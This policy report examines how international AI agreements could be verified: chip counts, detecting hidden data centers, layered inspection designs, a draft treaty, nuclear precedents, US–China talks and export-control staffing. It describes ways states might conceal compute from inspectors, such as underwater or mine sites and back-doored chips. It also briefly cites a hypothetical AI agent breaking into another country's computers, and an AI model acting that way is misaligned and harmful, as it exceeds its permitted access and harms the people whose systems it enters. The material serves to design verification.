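That limit is uncertain, though. The estimate for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the million chips in question. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks chips by owner rather than location, so a chip in Shenzhen could appear under a company in Singapore. Its Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips. The count is out of date too, since it describes roughly the end of 2025 and the computing power of new chips sold doubles about every nine months.

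Governments could find more chips by using the sellers' own records. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If the total were 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the 1.5% left unfound would be about 300,000.

A state could also start hiding computing power before it signs an agreement. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, starting a year before a deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. These forecasts cover one scenario, but they suggest that even a good count would leave some hidden computing power to find.

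### What a data center looks like from above

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is hard to fit indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. They identify the type of unit, count the units and fans, and multiply by the capacity of each unit. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, this method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

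Analysts can easily misread satellite images of data centers if they don't understand cooling. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external cooling. Imagery analysts therefore need training in how data centers work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

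The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia that now has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. In March 2026, one building still had a crane over it and no water vapor above its cooling towers. By May, analysts could see cars parked outside and colored streaks from moving fans, and concluded that the building was running. But nobody was hiding this site, whose construction began with an official ceremony.

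Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered 46% of global AI computing power, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had cited an earlier figure of 15%. The improvement shows how much a small research group can find, but many of its leads come from news reports, company announcements and permits, which a secret project would avoid creating.

### How the signs fade

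Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data center would have to be to look like any other building. They compared three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
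| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container.

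The main test of these limits used a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, since a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

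Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis. They say that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect. They are very uncertain about deliberate concealment. They think inspectors could not rule out that a state was hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger site would be difficult to hide.

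Newer chips make hidden data centers harder to find, because satellites detect cooling equipment and newer chips need less of it for the same computing power. A Rubin GPU performs nearly nine times as many eight-bit operations per second as an H100, so 16 Rubin racks could match 10,000 H100s. At their maximum rating, the racks would draw about 3.6 megawatts, close to the largest site that Clymer's program missed. Data centers with Huawei's chips are much easier to find, because the same capacity would need about 21 megawatts at Horinger's ratio of power to computing.

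### Following the electricity

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night than during the day. A data center draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, so a utility's records could reveal one even if the building looked ordinary.

A flat load doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. A one-megawatt load could also come from a large hospital or cold-storage warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten found no distinguishing power signature at 100 kilowatts. Power engineers could rule out some buildings by comparing a customer's load with what its declared machinery should use, but they would need the utility's cooperation. A state hiding its own data center could order the utility to refuse.

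The state could also generate the power itself. The 2025 catalog *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity on that scale. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions the possibility of putting the data center inside a power plant.

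### Underground and underwater

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising because heat is difficult to mask, but note that an operator could pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of putting 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a site would need 150 to 200 megawatts and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods.

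Thermal satellites would probably miss an underwater data center. Even with the pods packed closely together, a current of 0.17 meters per second would limit the warming to about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers. They would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

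Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables an underwater data center needs. Repairs would also attract attention. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The operator of an underwater site would need either frequent visits by ship or a lot of spare equipment.

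Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians could reach the machines, and trucks could deliver the equipment without attracting notice. Seismic sensors can detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. A state could also defeat the sensors by dampening the vibrations.

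### People, money and signals

A secret data center needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, citing a US program that pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports of securities violations. The program paid three people a total of $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. An engineer on a secret government project would face much greater danger and might have no safe way to contact inspectors. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, which would at least give employees a chance to speak.

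Financial investigators could look for large payments to chip makers, server companies and builders, and compare them with customs records. At the price Morgan Stanley estimated, 16 Rubin racks would cost about $125 million. A bank might question a payment that large from an unknown company, but a buyer could split it among several shell companies. Payments between state-owned companies in the same country would be even harder for foreigners to see.

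Signals intelligence, which includes intercepting communications, might pick up officials or contractors discussing a project. It is less useful for detecting the training itself, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding a site, power records 40% and informants 30%, the chance that at least one would succeed is 79%, assuming the methods fail independently. But a data center in a mine with its own generator could evade both satellites and power records, leaving inspectors with little more than the 30% chance from informants.

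### Smaller sites, and more of them

How small a site inspectors must be able to find depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. At full theoretical speed with eight-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s would take about 58 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, 1,000 would take 19 months, and 100 would take 16 years. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to a tenth, a site with 1,000 H100s could finish in 58 days. Inspectors would then have to find buildings that look like hospitals and supermarkets from above. Some proposed treaties would monitor clusters of only 16 H100s.

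A developer could also split a large training run among many small sites, which is more practical with training methods that exchange data less often. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have the same total computing power as one site with 10,000, and none of the ten would need cooling towers.

Splitting the work across sites creates other risks for the cheater. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. This is plausible partly because each additional site gives inspectors another chance to find the operation. If they had a 5% chance of finding each site in a given year, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20 that year. Records or staff at that site might then lead them to the others.

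## Could these tools verify an agreement between rival states?

A state that breaks a treaty has many more ways to cheat than a smuggler does. It can falsify factory records, coach staff before interviews, and declare a building a military secret to keep inspectors out. It may also have made some of the instruments the inspectors use.

By signing, though, the state has agreed to inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making a refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Inspectors would still need evidence to justify asking for access to a particular building.

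### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and designed a system for verifying compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One such rule might require developers, before widely releasing a new model, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to establish that the declared model is the one the developer trained and is now running, that it passed the tests, that the known data centers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers.

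The design has six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters, which inspectors would combine with re-running samples of the work. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

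They describe the layers as largely independent, but some share weaknesses. Taps and sensors would probably both need a trusted cluster to analyze secret data, so an attacker who corrupted the cluster could defeat both. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the staff are loyal or frightened enough. Suppose a cheater has a 30% chance of defeating any one layer. With six independent layers, the chance of defeating them all is about 1 in 1,400. If defeating one layer in either of those pairs always defeats the other, there are in effect only four layers, and the chance rises to about 1 in 120. That is still good protection, provided the cheater's chance against each layer is as low as 30%.

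The layers that depend on people, whistleblower programs and interviews, could start soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they give no date for that. The missing pieces include suitable network taps, small clusters that both sides can guard, and ways to test for training data designed to fool inspectors. The strongest version of the on-chip layer would also require chip makers to adopt new, openly published security designs, and states might have to replace chips already in use.

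### Sharing is easier to verify than limits

Harack and colleagues asked more broadly which kinds of AI agreement states could verify. They made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. A verification scheme that works under these assumptions should also work under easier conditions.

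Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Their ratings show which ones:

| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
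| Pool resources toward a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states could verify today are about sharing. A treaty to limit AI development is in the fifth row, so states could not verify one until they had the verification hardware and the mutually verified data center.

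The forecast for that row depends on governments starting and funding the work. It also comes from a small field. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the six-layer design and this study, and Aaron Scher, who worked on this study, also led the main draft treaty. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join.

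The treaty limits the total number of operations in a training run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | No restriction |

GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and would have needed approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would ban a new training run of that size. Developers could keep running existing models.

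Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At full theoretical speed with eight-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a year to reach the 10^24 limit, so the chip limit supports the ban fairly well. But they would reach 10^22, the level at which a run needs approval, in under four days, so an owner could start such a run without having enough chips to require monitoring.

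The chip limit also gets tighter in practice as chips improve. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, while two Rubin GPUs, which exceed the same limit, cost $110,000 by Morgan Stanley's estimate.

To apply these rules, the coalition would locate existing chips, bring them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would do much of the searching, helped by power records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features on the chips might allow fewer visits and more kinds of permitted work.

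The most controversial part of the treaty would ban some research on AI algorithms, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcing the ban would still be harder than counting chips, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm without leaving any physical trace.

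Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately. They proposed building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures, but their main text sets no timetable. They also warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive checks. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, a leading developer has said that AI is already helping to automate the development of its successors. Negotiators starting now would probably need stricter terms than those in the 2025 draft.

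The treaty would also leave states little time to respond to an open violation. If a country expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips could in theory complete a run of 10^24 operations in an hour and a half, and one of 10^26 in six days. Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. Licenses that expire could slow a violator, but only if its engineers couldn't disable them.

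### How rivals could trust the same device

Every technical layer needs some equipment that both sides trust. The inspectors worry that a device made by the inspected state will report false results, and the inspected state worries that one made by the inspectors will steal secrets.

Verification usually starts with joint design, in which engineers from both countries agree on a complete, published design and look for flaws in it. This doesn't prove that the factory followed the design, so both sides also need to examine the finished devices.

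The two sides could check the devices for tampering by destroying a random sample. If they ordered 1,000 devices, they could choose 50 after delivery, using random numbers that neither side can influence, as in the gateway for recording network traffic. Engineers would then strip the chips in those 50 devices layer by layer, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. If somebody had altered 50 of the 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be about 93%. With ten altered devices it would be about 40%, and with only one it would be 5%.

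Random destruction therefore works well against large-scale tampering but poorly against a single altered device. The system has to limit the damage one bad device can do, for example by having two devices measure the same cable and raising an alarm if their measurements differ. Matching a scanned chip to its design files also needs work, and Baker and colleagues list it among the unsolved research problems.

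Simple, old components make the examination easier. Physicists at Princeton used the 6502, a 1975 processor found in the Apple II, as the basis for a prototype instrument for inspecting nuclear warheads. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can trace the whole circuit, and nobody in 1975 could have planned a back door for a future warhead inspection. A power meter that takes one reading a second could use similar parts. An optical splitter is even simpler because it has no transistors.

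This approach fails for the trusted cluster, which needs modern AI chips with tens of billions of transistors to re-run samples of modern AI work. Protecting the operator's secrets is easier. If the cluster has no other connection to the outside and answers 300 challenges with only a yes or no, on a fixed schedule, it can reveal at most 300 bits, compared with the 8 trillion in a one-terabyte model.

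Confirming that the answers are true is harder. A chip with a back door could report a match when the operator had lied. Inspectors could test the cluster by feeding it work they knew was false, but an operator who had planted the back door could hide its trigger in their own data, so the inspectors' tests would never activate it. The two sides could run each challenge on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so a cheater would need a back door in each. But the two kinds of chip round differently, which would still leave some room for cheating.

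### What nuclear inspections can teach

Supporters of AI verification often point to the Cold War. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data while they were enemies.

The Joint Verification Experiment is probably the most useful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. American officials wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushed it, while Soviet officials preferred seismometers. In August and September 1988, each country's scientists brought instruments to the other's test site and measured a real explosion. The governments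 agreed on verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

Amodo names this experiment as a model for AI, although the firm has a commercial interest in the idea. In a small AI version, American and Chinese engineers could attach taps and power meters to one rack, run an agreed job and then try to cheat. Each side would learn which of the other's objections were technical. One weakness in the comparison is that seismometers in other countries can detect a large nuclear test, whereas a training run sends out no signal that carries so far.

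The START treaties, which began limiting long-range nuclear weapons in the 1990s, show how a state can prove the number of warheads on a missile without revealing their design. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count the covered objects but not see how they were built. Sending inspectors hashes instead of model weights follows the same principle.

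Under an earlier treaty, signed in 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what came out of the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. That experience is directly relevant to proposals to monitor chip factories. But inspectors at a chip factory would also need to follow production inside the building, because a worker could carry several AI chips out in a backpack.

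The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits. Compute accounting would apply the same method to chip-hours. Iraq's secret weapons program, discovered after the 1991 Gulf War, showed the IAEA the danger of inspecting only declared sites. Many states have since accepted wider inspections.

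Two differences weaken the comparison with nuclear inspections. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little over time, so the IAEA can use a fixed threshold of 8 kilograms, but the amount of computing that matters for AI would fall every year unless research stopped. The IAEA also doesn't inspect the military programs of the United States and China, because the main nuclear treaty recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states. An AI agreement would require inspections in both countries, which have the most power to refuse them.

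China has some experience hosting foreign inspectors. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, IAEA inspectors work there alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies, which provide technical verification despite having little political independence. But China's military has much less practice with foreign inspectors than Russia's does, because China was not a party to the US–Soviet missile treaties.

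*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also looks for lessons in past security agreements. It leaves open how a governing body could build in enough technical expertise to keep up with AI, which changes much faster than the technology nuclear inspectors faced.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any inspections. They held one round of talks in Geneva in 2024, and that November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* recounts. New talks were among the main results of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

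China's Commerce Ministry said the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The White House then announced a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

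The channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries could use it when, for example, an AI agent in one breaks into computers in the other. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Even a working channel will carry only what each side chooses to tell the other, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

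In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. On television, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this one of the trip's major achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

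A promise to keep humans in control of AI-enabled weapons would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate these weapons as the least verifiable subject they studied, partly because no military wants a rival to examine its weapons' software. An inspector might confirm that a control room has a chair and a button for a human operator, but not that the operator will make the decision in a war. The promise may still be worth having, but it gives neither country practice in checking the other.

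### The July appeal and a joint paper

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI developers called on the US government to help create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. More than 1,300 people supported the appeal, according to the Washington think tank IFP, which wants officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That many supporters shows that the idea has reached well beyond treaty campaigners. But the appeal doesn't commit the employees' companies to accepting inspectors, and those companies would be among the first that a treaty constrained.

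On November 24, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from the United States, China and other countries. The paper explains how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. It also considers how the United States and China could research verification tools that both would trust.

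The paper matters mainly because authors from both countries signed a single account of the problem. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities. Neither government has adopted the paper's proposals.

### Would politics stop an agreement first?

Some sceptics think AI is unsuited to arms control. The defense think tank NIPP (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industrial inputs such as computing power, factories and talent, so both governments make a category error when they treat it as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. This is a good argument against simply copying a missile treaty, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. It is less convincing against verification as a whole, because inspectors can count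 chips, and researchers are developing ways to check what the chips do.

NIPP also argues that China, which is behind in advanced models and chips, would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they accept this because they consider the race more dangerous. A government that doesn't share that view has little reason to give up a lead, however good the inspections are.

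Chinese experts have their own objections. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, complains that judgments about which models are dangerous rely mostly on standards American institutions wrote for American products. Rival states could address this for a network tap by designing it together. Agreeing on the tests a model has to pass would be harder, because those tests involve judgments about what counts as harm.

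Fear of espionage could stop an agreement even if both sides wanted one. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own treaty. Harack and colleagues call the tension between openness and security the central political challenge for some agreements. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Hashes and isolated clusters would largely achieve this for model weights. But they would not hide a military data center's location, size or power supply from inspectors on site, and a rival could use that information to choose targets.

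The two countries' diplomatic record also gives little reason for optimism. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* say Beijing has a history of deception in arms control and would use talks to complain about export controls. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

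All this suggests that a lack of political will, more than the limits of technology, prevents an agreement today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that leaders are committed to cooperation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects countries to make the most important decisions internally, guided by self-interest, though it still sees value in talks that let each side learn about the other's safety practices.

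However, political will can change faster than hardware can be developed. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to fairly quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a serious AI accident might do the same. If leaders then wanted limits on data centers within months, the tools would still need several years of work. In the meantime, verification would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies and inspectors living at the largest sites.

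The disagreement is therefore partly about what to do before anyone wants a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and includes technical experts in each delegation. IFP wants the same talks to prepare for verification. A joint test on one rack could satisfy both, because it would not commit either country to any limit. The engineers could use Nvidia's H200, which Amodo is already using in its pilot and China can buy under license.

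## Do export control agencies have the engineers they need?

US export controls are already in force, while rival states may never agree on inspections. BIS has to apply the controls with the staff it has, who also handle exports of radars, satellite parts, some firearms and many other goods. Export Administration, the branch of BIS that employs its licensing officers and engineers, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Between 2013 and 2023, the number of license applications it processed each year rose by half.

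### One chip case from start to finish

Suppose a server maker wants to send 5,000 controlled AI chips to a new data center in Malaysia. If the company asks BIS to classify the chip, an engineer in Export Administration does so.

A licensing officer handles the license application for the sale and normally sends it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approving the license, denying it or returning the application without action. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee. The reviewers can also propose conditions, such as barring the buyer from letting certain customers use the servers.

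While the departments review the application, BIS screens the buyer against its internal watch lists. It may also produce a bona fides report on how risky a foreign company is to deal with. Analysts in BIS's other main branch, Export Enforcement, look for leads, such as a buyer ordering more servers than its building could power.

Export control officers work abroad, and one might visit the Malaysian company before BIS decides on the license, or visit the data center after delivery to see whether the servers are there. Both visits count as end-use checks. BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks in 2023 across all the goods it controls.

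If the servers are missing, a special agent investigates. Special agents have police powers and can legally search shipments at the border and work undercover. BIS handles both civil and criminal enforcement, as Peters explained in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). It can fine companies on its own, but only the Justice Department can prosecute them.

The case then returns to an engineer, because a prosecutor has to prove both that the servers ended up in Shenzhen and that the chips inside needed a license for that destination on the day they left. BIS calls the second finding a licensing determination. The agency has changed its chip rules several times since 2022, so the engineer has to apply the version in force on the shipping date. The engineer may also have to defend the calculation in court against the defense's expert. BIS made 3,411 licensing determinations in 2023,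 up from 2,222 ten years earlier.

### How many people BIS wants

The Trump administration has asked for large increases in the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) two years in a row. The bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* sets out the first request. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the second before a House committee in July 2026 (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

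| | Fiscal 2024 | 2026 request | 2026 actual | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS funding | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| BIS positions | 585 | 830 | about 630 (calculated) | 1,077 |
| Enforcement funding | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |

The 1,077 positions in BIS's 2027 budget request are the total, including existing positions. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* (2026) incorrectly describes them as positions BIS wants to add. BIS's 2026 budget document requested "$303 million and 830 positions", and its tables show that the 830 were 585 existing positions plus 245 new ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) gives the 2027 request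 in the same form, as $450 million and 1,077 positions.

The individual increases support reading 1,077 as the total staff BIS requested. Kessler's figures come to 370 new enforcement positions and 38 for engineers and other technical experts, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list another 40 for tariff investigations, for a total of 448. Subtracting 448 from 1,077 leaves a current staff of about 630, which is plausible for an agency that had 585 positions in 2024. If BIS wanted to add 1,077 positions, it would be asking for a staff of about 1,700.

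Most of the new enforcement staff would be agents. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 40 overseas officers, which would raise the number abroad from 25 to 65. These add up to 387, slightly more than Kessler's 370, perhaps because the categories overlap.

BIS has a good case for more agents. Its 2026 request said that each agent had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. The request would slightly more than double the size of the enforcement unit, although Kessler told the committee that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". If the number of agents grew in proportion to the unit and the number of cases stayed the same, each agent would have about 12 cases.

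The increase in technical staff is much smaller. The 38 positions would cost $11.7 million and make up about one in twelve of the new jobs. That is twice the 19 that BIS requested for 2026. BIS wants slightly more new staff, 40, to work on tariffs. Export Administration also runs tariff investigations under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons, and has started more than a dozen since early 2025.

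More overseas officers could make many more visits, but they would need training to collect signed identity reports from chips. Otherwise smugglers could still try to fool them with dummy servers, as in the Southeast Asian case.

### What Congress has done with the request

Congress has not yet passed a 2027 budget for BIS. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) included the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft from November, includes about $414 million. Both would be very large increases over the current budget, much larger than the difference between them.

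The two bills also differ in how much money BIS could spend without a deadline. The House committee's bill sets the amount at $180 million and the Senate committee's at $94 million. Deadlines affect hiring, because an agency that has to spend everything by September can't easily wait for the right engineer.

By late November, the House had passed only three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (Akin, 2026). The government is running on a temporary measure that mostly continues 2026 funding and expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that another temporary measure is most likely and could last until February or March. Half the fiscal year will be over by the end of March. Democrats will take control of Congress in January and may want different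 spending levels.

The 2026 request was only partly met, which is a reason for caution. The administration asked for 226 more enforcement positions than in 2024, and by July 2026 the unit had 52 more. Total funding rose by $44 million of the $112 million requested, based on the figure in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*.

In March 2025, the White House budget office also withheld $20 million of emergency funding that Congress had approved, about a tenth of BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Democratic senators called this illegal. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee also challenged the White House's authority to release only part of the emergency money in the spending law. This gives managers good reason to hesitate before planning for staff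 two or three years ahead.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that new agents would bring in three to ten times their annual cost in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). His claim has some support, since BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few big cases can account for most of a year's fines. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) reports just over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, and BIS's recent settlement with Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, was worth $252 million. An agent who stops a shipment of AI chips might bring in no fines, because a smuggler's shell company may have no money to pay them.

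### More applications, but no long-term plan

Export Administration processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. Applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174. Licensing officers have a higher load than this average, because many people in the branch do other work. Formal requests to classify a product fell by a third over the same period, to 3,700, so the growth has been in judging particular sales.

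BIS gained 182 positions between 2013 and 2024. Of these, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications and technology from foreign interference. That office's best-known rule deals with Chinese and Russian components in cars. Nearly all the other new positions went to enforcement.

GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for the size or skills of its workforce. BIS last assessed the whole bureau in 2016 and meant to use the results for its budgets from 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of the assessment in the bureau's budget requests for those years. Officials couldn't tell GAO whether anyone had used it after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

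Officials said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. In March 2024, BIS wrote a new assessment that called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. It told GAO that the numbers came from a staffing model, but didn't include the model in the material it supplied.
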